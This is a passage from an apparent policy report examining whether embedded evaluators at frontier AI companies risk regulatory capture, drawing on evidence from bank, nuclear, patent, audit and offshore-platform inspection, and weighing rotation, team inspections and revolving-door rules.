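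Interviews should be private, and the inspector should choose whom to see. If she talks to forty people, some of them picked at random, the company can't easily work out which two had something to tell her. Requiring staff to log these conversations would remove that protection if the company could read the log. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with evaluators, which would help employees regardless of what happened in his own case. Legal protection is patchy. SB 53 covers whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department may not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

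These rights are of little use to an inspector who can't interpret what she finds. She needs colleagues who can read training code and run their own analysis, preferably on computers that the developer doesn't control. METR, one of the best-known organisations in the field, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. An overseer with more engineers could check a larger share of the evidence by hand than the Hugging Face investigators did, and would depend less on the company's employees to explain the records.

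## Do inspectors who work inside a company come to see things its way?

An inspector with full access still has to decide what counts as a problem, and inside a company she decides this among people she sees every day. The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that such contact can shift her judgement without a bribe or even a good argument. He asks why US regulators sided with banks so often in the two decades before the crash of 2007 to 2009. Some may have had an eye on jobs in finance, but many seem to have sincerely believed that lightly regulated markets served the public. Kwak suggests three ways in which they could have come to believe it:

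- Identity: people lean towards the views of those they regard as their own group.
- Status: people lean towards the views of those they look up to.
- Relationships: people lean towards the views of those they know.

He expects these influences to matter most when a question is complex and the agency has little time for it. An overseer who can't settle the question from the evidence relies on people she trusts. Evaluators of frontier AI often face such questions, for example whether a company monitors its own models well enough.

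### Sharing an office, a chat system and a vocabulary

Even trivial or random groupings can create loyalty. In an experiment that Kwak describes, the economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li sorted people into trivial groups. Participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted their own platoon more than others, although the army had formed the platoons at random.

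An embedded evaluator's daily work encourages her to identify with the company. She carries a company laptop, reads the company's chat channels and picks up its abbreviations, and after a few months she may say "we" when she means the company. Anthropic encourages its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues in alignment research. That should help METR find things out, but it also encourages both sides to feel that they belong together.

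Kwak describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the institution's usual government regulator, which kept staff on site. The inspector may only have been saying, clumsily, "I work in this building", but had still grouped himself or herself with the bank rather than with the visiting officials.

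How an overseer sees her own job also affects how readily she accepts a company's view. In the 1990s a US bank regulator proposed a rule that counted credit card late fees as interest, which spared Citibank from California's limits on those fees. Kwak thinks a regulator who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more receptive to the argument that the rule makes credit cheaper than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary borrowers. An AI evaluator could think of herself as the public's inspector, or as one of many people trying to get a dangerous technology right. Both are honourable, but the second makes it easier to accept that a problem can wait until after the launch.

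In one experiment on status, researchers told some participants that a trivia quiz had made them "stars", though the researchers had in effect assigned the labels at random. Other players then offered the stars more money. Banks had status too, with wealth, glamour and famous economists on their side. When they wanted to use statistical models to set how much capital they held, regulators who might not understand the mathematics had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory backed by Nobel laureates.

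Frontier developers have the same advantages, and often only the people who built a system can explain it. If a celebrated researcher tells an evaluator that a strange result is a bug in her test, she needs a lot of confidence to report it anyway. Because he will often be right, it is harder for her to notice when he is wrong.

People respond to those who see them often. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on how fast the colleagues directly behind her worked, but not if their shifts rarely overlapped. Kwak also quotes the blogger Steve Waldman, who left a friendly meeting at the US Treasury with more sympathy for the officials and concluded that he had "been corrupted, a little", though the only material benefit on offer was cookies. A harsh finding about an AI company's monitoring also reflects on the few people who built it. An evaluator who eats lunch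 with them will look for a kinder way to put it, and may well persuade herself that the kinder wording is more accurate.

None of these experiments tested regulators making real decisions. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because a regulator who sides with industry nearly always has respectable reasons too. Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" conceded the difficulty, since regulatory decisions always have several causes and hardly anyone has data on regulators' social lives. His chapter is best read as a plausible account of how influence could work, and evidence that it does work that way has to come from inside regulators.

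### What Beim heard at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises the largest Wall Street banks as part of the US central bank, examined itself in 2009. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, told a Senate committee that William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, telephoned him that spring and invited him to study systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some banks brings down the rest (Beim, 2014). Beim was not a complete outsider, as he had already done a study that he believed had changed how examiners worked.

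Dudley wanted to know why the New York Fed had missed the crisis and how it could do better. According to a ProPublica story that Common Dreams (2014) republished, he gave Beim unlimited access on condition that the results stayed secret. Beim interviewed dozens of employees, who told him, to his surprise, that the biggest obstacle to supervising the banks was the Fed's own culture, which had become too averse to risk and too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who too often watered down their findings to fit an agreed institutional view. Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up.

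The promise of secrecy probably made these interviews more candid than most. Still, Beim was asking people to explain a disaster that had just happened under their supervision, and it is more comfortable to blame the culture than oneself. He also didn't compare them with a regulator that kept its distance from banks, so his study can't show that contact caused the deference.

His findings suggest that inspectors' sympathies are only part of the problem. Examiners deferred to their own managers as well as to the banks, and the two kinds of deference reinforce each other. If every finding needs consensus, a few managers who sympathise with a bank can soften the work of a whole team, including members who have stayed independent. A government that puts independent-minded inspectors into an AI company could likewise lose most of the benefit if managers weaken their findings in review.

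### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Two years after Beim's study, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, who said it assigned her to examine Goldman Sachs and its policies on conflicts of interest. She worked at the Fed for seven months, ProPublica reported. According to Truthdig's *Regulator Says She Was Fired for Not Covering Up Goldman Sachs’ Conflicts*, a group of examiners agreed at a meeting in March 2012 that Goldman's procedures for preventing such conflicts were inadequate. Segarra says her superiors then told her to change her findings and that the Fed fired her in May because she refused.

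She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and journalists made the recordings public in September 2014. In one, made shortly before her dismissal, her supervisor repeatedly tries to talk her out of her conclusion that Goldman lacked a proper conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and defended the integrity of its supervision.

She also lost in court. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed her suit that April, calling her failure to connect her disclosure of Goldman's alleged violations to her firing "fatal". The 1989 law she relied on protects bank examiners who disclose information, but the judge read it as not protecting an examiner whose superiors ask her to alter information, ProPublica explained. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, the Associated Press reported. Because the case ended before a trial, no court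 decided whether the New York Fed had gone easy on Goldman.

The recordings are strong evidence that a supervisor pressed an examiner to soften a finding, but much weaker evidence of why. He may have been protecting the bank, or he may have thought she was wrong, since whether a bank's scattered rules add up to a policy is a matter of judgement. At a U.S. Senate hearing in November 2014, a senator said that former employees had made troubling reports about other examination teams too, and that it seemed to be "back to business as usual" at the New York Fed. But former employees with a grievance are unrepresentative, since satisfied ones had little reason to come forward.

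Segarra is a counterexample to the simplest version of Kwak's theory. She spent seven months examining one of the most prestigious firms in the world and became more critical of it than her employer was. That may have been too little time to change her views, or she may have been someone whose views wouldn't change. Either way, her departure left the New York Fed with the examiners who went along.

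### Soft attitudes and tough inspections

The strongest evidence against a simple story of capture comes from a much less glamorous industry. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied government inspectors of Australian nursing homes and found that capture was not a single trait. It came in three forms that did not reduce to one another:

| Form of capture | What predicted it |
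|---|---|
| Identifying with the industry | Hoping to get a job in the industry |
| Sympathising with the problems homes face in meeting standards | Hoping to get a job in the industry |
| Lacking toughness in attitudes to enforcement | Having been a senior manager in the industry |

An inspector could therefore sympathise with a struggling nursing home and still believe in strict enforcement. More surprisingly, neither captured attitudes nor past and hoped-for industry jobs did much to explain how strictly inspectors enforced the rules in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on the inspector's history, and that its remedies need to fit the situation.

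This is a reason to be cautious about inferring bias from friendliness. An evaluator who likes Anthropic's engineers and says so may write the same report as a colder colleague. But nursing-home inspectors judge homes against a set of standards, which limits how much sympathy can affect their findings. Embedded AI evaluators mostly have no such standards, so Kwak's theory predicts that their feelings will matter more. Nursing-home inspectors also don't normally work from a desk inside the homes they inspect, as embedded evaluators do at AI companies.

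Research on bank supervisors is less reassuring. Those who identified with the financial sector performed their tasks worse, although a strong sense of professional identity reduced the effect. This fits Kwak's point about how overseers see their own role, and suggests evaluators need their own colleagues and standards as much as they need distance from the company.

Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, which could make an inspectorate softer without changing anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency employs 50 tough and 50 soft inspectors. Each year 20% of the tough ones and 10% of the soft ones leave, and half of the replacements are tough. In the first year, ten tough inspectors leave and only seven or eight join. The number of tough inspectors eventually settles at about 33. A researcher who interviewed each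 inspector on arrival and again on departure would find no sign that anyone had come to side with the companies.

### Why a closer inspector may still be the better one

Defenders of resident inspectors argue that a complicated organisation is hard to understand from outside. Each nuclear plant develops its own culture and way of doing things, and accidents can begin in routine operation, when no inspection is scheduled. An inspector with an office at the plant learns how it normally runs, so she can recognise when something is off. Staff who know her may mention a worry long before it appears in an official report. They also know she will still be there next month, which gives both sides a reason not to mislead each other.

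The same reasoning applies at least as well to AI companies, which change their internal systems continuously and whose staff are often the first to notice that a model is behaving strangely. Critics of close oversight have to show that the loss of candour from familiarity outweighs the gain in knowledge. The answer probably depends on the type of problem. In this made-up comparison, a visiting inspector notices less than a resident one but is more willing to call what she sees a problem.

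| | Visitor notices | Visitor reports | Reaches the public | Resident notices | Resident reports | Reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear breach of a rule | 30% | 100% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Matter of judgement | 20% | 80% | 16% | 50% | 30% | 15% |

The resident inspector is far better than an outside one at catching clear breaches, but she has no advantage on matters of judgement because she has come to share the company's sense of what is acceptable. If that is roughly how it works, governments should want inspectors on the inside. They should also turn matters of judgement into clear breaches by writing down in advance, for as many questions as possible, what would count as a failure. Apollo Research's four testable claims about OpenAI's models are a step in this direction.

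An overseer can also know a company well without working in its offices. The Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the largest US banks in 2014, and some bank regulators keep such staff permanently in the banks' offices. British regulators tend not to, because they can do nearly all the work remotely. Under a similar arrangement for AI, evaluators would have a standing right to logs and interviews but work elsewhere. They would miss overheard conversations, which may be the most valuable part of being on site. Moving inspectors between companies after a fixed term is another way to limit familiarity, though they would lose some knowledge of each company.

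### Evaluators and developers from the same community

Kwak describes regulators who gradually grow closer to the bankers they meet at work. In AI, many evaluators and developers were already close before the evaluation began. Developers' employees donate to Transluce, for example, and some of the researchers OpenAI dismissed had been chatting privately with an outside safety researcher. People also move from developers to evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, and METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, credits him for work on evaluations and infrastructure, as Bak-Coleman points out.

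Evaluators and safety staff also share the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a possibility most of the public has only recently begun to consider. In finance, by contrast, Kwak notes that few people became bank regulators to protect consumers. The US Environmental Protection Agency may be a closer comparison, since scholars often cite it as an agency its industries haven't captured. Kwak suggests this is because people who seek work there probably already care about the environment and expect themselves to defend it. People who join METR or Apollo presumably have similar expectations of themselves.

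The effect of these ties on an evaluator's judgement has to be inferred, and they could make the evaluator either more lenient towards the company or more critical of it. An evaluator who identifies with a company's safety researchers may adopt their worries and criticise its executives more harshly than a stranger would. An evaluator who knew the dismissed OpenAI researchers well could have heard their warning about new model designs early and taken it seriously. An outsider might reasonably ask whether such shared alarm is excessive, since friends who agree seldom test their assumptions very hard.

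The same trust could make her too lenient about the safety team's work. If researchers she admires tell her they have checked a model for deception, she may not check it herself. The safety team does much of the work that embedded evaluators are there to assess, such as monitoring and alignment tests. So she might object strongly to a rushed launch but not look hard enough at the tests that were supposed to justify it.

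Deference could also come more generally from shared beliefs about the industry. Kwak quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz's view that people who associate with bankers come to believe "what's good for Wall Street is good for America". An evaluator who thinks that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that a careful company had better build it first, can reach a similar conclusion about a developer she regards as careful. She might then hesitate to publish a finding that would help a more reckless rival. Nobody has documented an evaluator doing this, but it would not require corruption, and she could justify it to herself as concern for the public.

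There has hardly been time to measure any of these effects. METR's team arrived at Anthropic in October 2026, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessors only in November. Alex Meinke of Apollo was publicly criticising OpenAI's terms by early December, but that was within weeks of the announcement, before daily contact could have had much effect. A similar complaint near the end of Apollo's four months would be better evidence that its team had remained independent.

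## Do rotation and team inspections protect inspectors' judgement?

An agency that fears its inspectors will grow too close to a company can limit how long they stay or have them work in teams. Under rotation, an inspector moves to another company or site after a fixed term, and someone with no friends there takes over. In a team inspection, several people examine the same thing, so one person's sympathy for the company doesn't decide the finding. But rotation means each new inspector has to learn the company from scratch, and team inspections leave fewer people to inspect other sites.

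Rotation may also affect inspectors before they leave, because an inspector who expects a successor to read her files has a reason to keep anything embarrassing out of them.

### Limits on how long an inspector can stay

In finance, five years is a common limit on how long one person can oversee the same company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accountant from leading the audit of a listed US company for more than five years in a row. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally rotates the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. These limits apply to individuals, so the same audit firm can keep a client for decades. California is stricter about greenhouse gas reports and requires companies to change the firm that verifies their figures every six years (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*).

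The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most relevant rule because it covers resident inspectors. From 1997, they could stay at one plant for up to seven years. In 2024, the NRC issued guidance that allowed exceptions, but another of its manuals kept the fixed limit. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that this inconsistency could undermine confidence in the regulator. The NRC resolved the inconsistency by removing the stricter text, and in September 2025 it raised the general limit to ten years.

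The agency lengthened the term because it was struggling to fill resident inspector posts. Resident inspectors live near their plants, so the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years, as Commissioner Hanson (2025) wrote when he voted for the longer term. The agency's staff considered objectivity and concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of it. In *Staff Requirements*, the memo recording the decision, Safford (2025) tells staff to assess later how the change has affected recruitment and retention, but doesn't ask them to check whether inspectors who stay longer become more lenient.

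The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. It also calls for managers to watch each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and to record the inspector's objectivity in the annual review. The manual defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", so hostility towards a plant counts as a lack of objectivity too. Managers also ask the plant's staff about their dealings with inspectors. This could reveal that an inspector is bullying staff, but it gives the plant some influence over how the agency judges its inspectors.

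In 2025 the NRC gave itself its worst rating, red, on a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which presumably tracks the time residents spend at other sites. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, attributes the rating to that year's government shutdown and expects it to recover. Even so, the agency fell short on one of its safeguards in the same year it decided to rely more on those safeguards.

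### What a fresh pair of eyes finds

Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers followed rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different audits of the same factory. They also allowed for the tendency of later audits to find fewer problems as factories fix them.

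When someone on the team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. This effect is small, half the size of the 8% drop when the factory or its agent paid for the audit. Teams reported about 0.14 more violations for each extra course their best-trained member had taken, so two extra courses roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. More experienced teams also reported more violations, though the gain shrank with each year of experience. All-male teams reported the fewest, while all-female teams reported 6% more and mixed teams 7% more.

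Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors reported, and the true number is unknown. A returning auditor may go easier on people she knows, or may focus on the problems she found last time and miss new ones. A different auditor would help in either case, but only if she is as well trained as the person she replaces. The audit company assigned people mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely to have deliberately sent lenient auditors back to good factories.

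The evidence on rotation from financial audits is mixed. In China, *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in an outgoing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase in the last year fits the idea that people work more carefully when a successor will soon see their work. In the United States, *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found worse financial reporting in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, consistent with expertise leaving with the old partner. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used data from the US audit regulator, found neither a decline in quality over a partner's term nor much benefit from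 a fresh look.

The American results may be muted because audit firms know years in advance when a partner has to leave and can prepare the handover. Rotating the partner also does not change the firm's interest in keeping the client. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if it rotated its staff at a developer but still needed the developer to invite it back.

### Extra inspectors on oil platforms

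The effect of a larger inspection team is hard to measure because agencies tend to send more people where they expect more trouble. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) avoids this problem by using changes in team size caused by weather in the Gulf of Mexico. Inspectors flew to offshore oil and gas platforms by helicopter. When high winds closed part of a district, the inspectors due to go there joined colleagues flying to the open part. Some platforms therefore got an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to their safety.

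The study covered 2,008 annual inspections in one large district between 2003 and 2010. An extra inspector added about 0.25 complete shutdowns per inspection, compared with an average of 0.03. The regulator's inspector general had estimated that a shutdown could cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day, so inspectors didn't order them lightly. Extra inspectors did not clearly increase the number of warnings.

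Muehlenbachs and colleagues suggest two reasons why team size might matter. Several inspectors can check more equipment, and they are harder to talk out of a penalty. Platform staff reportedly told inspectors things like "there goes my bonus", pressure that is easier to resist with a colleague present. Severe penalties rose but warnings did not, which fits the second explanation slightly better. However, an inspector working alone may also lack the time for the checks that lead to a shutdown.

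They conclude that an agency that favours tougher penalties should carry out fewer inspections with more people on each. An inspector sent out alone produced about 0.02 shutdowns on average, a twelfth of what the same inspector produced when added to a colleague's team. But the estimate for the added inspector is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.48. At the low end, adding her to a team would produce no more shutdowns than sending her out alone.

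A simpler comparison, which doesn't rely on the weather, suggests that adding a second inspector made little difference but adding a third made a lot. That result rests on only 89 three-person inspections, and the agency may have sent larger teams to worse platforms. The researchers found no clear effect on later accidents, but accidents were too rare for the study to rule one out.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013), also reported that inspectors who knew the offender better imposed milder penalties. The revision's title and abstract leave this finding out, so it deserves less weight than the result on team size, but it is consistent with the factory audits.

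A team protects judgement only if its members judge separately. Suppose each of three inspectors has a 30% chance of letting a problem pass. If they decide independently, the chance that all three let it pass is under 3%. If two of them follow the third, it is still 30%. Inspectors who share an office for a year will probably be somewhere in between. It would help if each wrote down her view before the team discussed it, since Beim found in interviews at the New York Fed that the search for an agreed view can weaken a finding.

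Embedded AI evaluators already work in teams, but each of the four organisations at OpenAI answers its own questions, so usually only one of them judges any given issue.

### What rotation would cost in AI

Suppose a government places four inspectors at each of five AI companies, for a total of 20 posts. If an inspector needs three months to learn a new company and achieves nothing useful in that time, the share of her posting lost to learning depends on how long she stays.

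| Term at one company | Inspector-years lost per year | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 25% |
| Two years | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| Five years | 1 | 5% |
| Ten years | 0.5 | 2.5% |

These drawbacks have to be weighed against the findings that familiarity would otherwise suppress. If familiarity suppressed only 4% of findings, as in the factories, the drawbacks of two-year terms would outweigh the benefits. Two-year terms would be worthwhile if familiarity suppressed more than about an eighth of findings, or a smaller share that included the most serious ones. Residents who spend every day with a company's staff are probably more at risk than auditors who return occasionally, but nobody has measured how much more.

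The three-month figure is also a guess. AI companies change their systems so often that some of what a long-serving inspector knows is out of date, so less is lost by replacing her. Her knowledge of the people, including who tends to play down bad news, stays useful for longer. A narrow brief also takes less time to learn. If Apollo had needed three months to learn its brief, its four months at OpenAI would have left only one month of full work.

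Relocation, the NRC's main difficulty with rotation, should be a much smaller problem in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an inspector could switch between them without moving house. But people with the skills to do the job are scarce. If a government can't find 20 good inspectors, frequent rotation will either leave posts empty or put weaker people in them, and the factory audits suggest that the loss of skill could easily outweigh the benefit of a fresh look.

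### Evaluators who may see only one company

Developers' fear for their trade secrets is an obstacle to rotation. It led them to discuss a ban, reported by Reuters, on inspectors working at two developers at once. METR has since agreed to work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently don't apply such a ban to whole organisations, though they may still apply it to individuals.

A ban on simultaneous work would still allow an inspector to move from one company to the next when her term ended. But she would arrive at OpenAI with fresh memories of Anthropic's systems, which is what the companies are worried about. They might ask for a gap between postings. A three-month gap would double the time lost with each move, unless the inspector could spend it on useful work, such as testing models that are already on sale.

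A strict one-company rule would also deprive inspectors of comparisons. Few written standards exist for embedded evaluation, so an inspector judging whether a company monitors its models well enough needs to know what other companies do. An inspector who has seen only one company is likely to treat its habits as normal. For this reason, the NRC sends its residents to another site for a week every year. The rule would prevent AI inspectors from making similar visits.

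Developers are right to worry about leaks, because a training method could be very valuable to a competitor. A reasonable compromise would be to assign most inspectors to one company each and let a few see them all, under strict confidentiality. Bank supervisors already run "horizontal" reviews, examining the same question at several banks. A few people with broad access are easier to vet than 20, although a leak by one of them would do more damage.

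The companies also discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams. This might prevent some leaks, but staff would be unlikely to speak freely to an inspector in front of a company observer. Limiting what evaluators can copy or take away would protect secrets and interfere less with the inspection.

### A stable core and visiting teams

An agency can stagger inspectors' terms so that it never replaces a whole team at once. With four inspectors on two-year terms, one would leave every six months. The agency would still lose 12.5% of its inspection capacity while new inspectors learned the company, but at least three inspectors would always know it. If all four left together, none of the inspectors would understand the company for three months, and it could time a risky launch for that period.

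When inspectors' terms are staggered, newcomers learn the job from the people already there, so a team that has come to accept a company's excuses will pass them on to each new member as facts about the company. Someone from outside the team therefore needs to review its work periodically.

With the same 20 posts, a government could station three residents at each company and form a visiting team from the other five people, which could spend about ten weeks a year at each. The visitors could repeat a sample of the residents' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and review the concerns the residents dropped. Those concerns are probably the best place to look for lost judgement, because a sympathetic inspector is more likely to excuse a problem than to miss it. Residents would have to record them, and might be tempted to leave some out.

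The nuclear industry has had a version of this, with resident inspectors at each plant and teams visiting from the NRC's regional offices. In 2026 the agency decided to rely less on the visiting teams. Each plant keeps at least two residents, and their presence should reduce the need for regional inspections, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The NRC says this will lower travel and staffing costs. Its staff also proposed cutting one engineering inspection team from seven people to six.

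This makes sense if visitors and residents do the same job, since the residents are already on site. But visitors can also notice when residents have become too comfortable, which residents can't easily see in themselves. With both changes, the NRC's residents will stay longer and fewer outsiders will check on them. A government that copies the nuclear model for AI should probably copy the version from before 2025.

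## Does staff movement between AI companies and overseers bias oversight, and do cooling-off periods help?

When an inspector's term at a company ends, she may move on to inspect another one, or she may join the company's staff. People also move the other way, because overseers often recruit specialists who learned their skills at a developer. Critics of this revolving door usually assume that it makes oversight softer. That is one possibility, but job moves can influence an overseer in three different ways:

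- Leniency to win a job: she goes easy on a company because she hopes it will hire her.
- Rigour to win a job: she is especially thorough because she wants future employers to see how good she is.
- Loyalty to a past employer: she used to work at the company and still sees things its way.

Whether the hope of a company job makes an overseer softer or tougher should depend on why companies hire former overseers. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) explain why. If a firm wants someone who understands complicated rules, a regulator can show her knowledge by enforcing them aggressively. If it wants someone with influence over her old colleagues, she does better to stay on good terms with everyone.

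### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found strong evidence of leniency at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. The cover page of each letter the office sends about an application names both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

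The researchers collected about a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015, of which the patent office granted 63%. They matched examiners' names to official lists of licensed patent practitioners to see which firms the examiners later joined. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked. The researchers also compared each examiner's decisions across firms, to account for examiners who are generous to everyone.

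| Law firm that filed the application | Extra chance of a patent, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The firm that later hired the examiner | 8.5 to 11.9 |
| Another firm in the same postal district | 4.2 to 7.5 |
| Another firm elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 |

The ranges cover different calculation methods, and the lowest figure in the last row could be due to chance. The second row is perhaps the most important for AI. An examiner who wants to work in Chicago doesn't know which Chicago firm will have a vacancy, and so has reason to be pleasant to all of them.

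Examiners might also favour a firm because it sends them good applications, and then want to work there for the same reason. Several results count against this. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring, and firms hired about three times as many examiners in 2005 as in 2009. Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old university, whose location predicts where people end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office were not. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

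None of this shows that anyone struck a deal, because, as Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, an unspoken understanding or just a habit of courtesy would produce the same pattern in the data. They also describe an office where one junior employee effectively makes the decision, because the supervisor's required review is mostly a "rubber stamp". Embedded AI evaluators write joint reports, which should reduce the influence of one person's ambitions. But an evaluator who hopes to work on frontier AI has only a handful of possible employers, and she may spend every day in the offices of one of them.

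### Ambitious lawyers at the SEC

There is evidence for the opposite effect at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the agency, about 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had left for other kinds of employer.

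Because 93% of cases settled, the researchers judged an SEC lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether she also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether she charged the chief executive personally, rather than by who won. Charging a chief executive annoys influential people, so a lawyer worried about her next job might avoid it.

In cases that involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages than those who did not. The two groups had similar rates of criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives. The difference was much clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this work won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more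 likely to involve charges against the chief executive. If those firms had been rewarding leniency, the lawyers they hired should have had weaker enforcement records.

There were also some signs of leniency. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. Connections are plausibly worth more in both cases.

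The study also covers only cases that the SEC brought, a large limitation that deHaan and colleagues acknowledge. A lawyer who wanted to do a firm a favour could have dropped the investigation before any charges, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of those it investigated without charging. DeHaan and colleagues checked for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, where dropping the matter would have been difficult. They found no difference in outcomes, which is reassuring but not conclusive. An AI evaluator could do a company a similar favour by not writing down a finding, which is the easiest way to suppress it.

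The patent and SEC results can both be true, because an overseer can be tough in general and soft on one company. Suppose an ambitious evaluator reports 60% of the problems she finds at the company where she wants to work and 90% of those she finds elsewhere, while an unambitious colleague reports 70% everywhere. If the ambitious evaluator splits her time equally between that company and the others, she reports 75% on average and looks tougher than her colleague. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while the SEC study mostly compared lawyers with each other.

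Something similar seems to happen at credit rating agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise a study by economist Elisabeth Kempf, in which analysts who later joined a company they had rated had given it slightly higher ratings, but were more accurate than other analysts overall. For an embedded evaluator, the treatment of one particular company matters more than overall accuracy, so the patent study is probably the better guide.

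### When bank regulators leave

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied when regulators change jobs, using 34,064 career histories from a professional networking site. The histories were of people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, other federal bank regulators or state banking departments.

Lucca and colleagues reasoned that if banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency, fewer regulators would move to private jobs when enforcement was strict, but more did. Their suggested explanation, the "regulatory schooling" view, is that regulators learn about complicated rules during strict periods and private employers pay for this knowledge. Under this view, regulators still have a reason to make rules more complicated than necessary, because they profit from complexity. AI evaluators could similarly come to favour elaborate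 tests that only people like them can run.

This evidence is weaker than that of the other two studies. It covers only how many people moved, so it can't show how any individual treated the bank that hired her. Banks in trouble also need former regulators most, so their demand might hide a good deal of leniency. Lucca and colleagues admit that their test is "naïve to some extent" and can't rule out favours at particular banks. They also cite a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, which found that commissioners who later worked in the industry voted in its favour more often in their final year.

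Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on whether departing SEC staff weaken enforcement inconclusive, which is fair for the SEC. Across all these studies, leniency seems most likely when one person makes the decision, nobody checks it closely, and the company that benefits is also a possible employer. Evaluators inside AI companies are almost by definition judging a possible employer, so the safeguards have to come from involving more people in each decision and checking it closely.

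### People who used to work at the company

There is less evidence on loyalty to a past employer, and it is mostly reassuring. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who did not, although this part of the study used a small sample. Past work in the industry also did little to explain how strictly the Australian nursing-home inspectors enforced the rules.

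AI overseers depend heavily on people who have worked for AI companies. At the UK AI Security Institute, chief technology officer Jade Leung came from OpenAI, and chief scientist Geoffrey Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Besides Tom Cunningham at METR, Bak-Coleman names Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used for persuasion. OpenAI lists Hewitt as a contributor to its published safety report on GPT-4o, and he later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how the same model behaves in conversations about mental health.

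Someone who has worked on a model knows where to look for its faults, but may also be reluctant to conclude that the earlier work missed something. In a case like Hewitt's, telling readers about the connection should be enough. If the reviewer's earlier job was to make the safeguard under review, someone else should judge it.

The US government has been much harsher about past jobs at developers. In April 2026 Collin Burns became director of the US testing centre and left within a week. According to NDTV, reports suggested that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Trump administration, so the reported objection may have had more to do with that dispute than with any risk that he would test leniently. His departure is poor evidence of bias, but it shows other industry specialists that the government may hold their last job against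 them.

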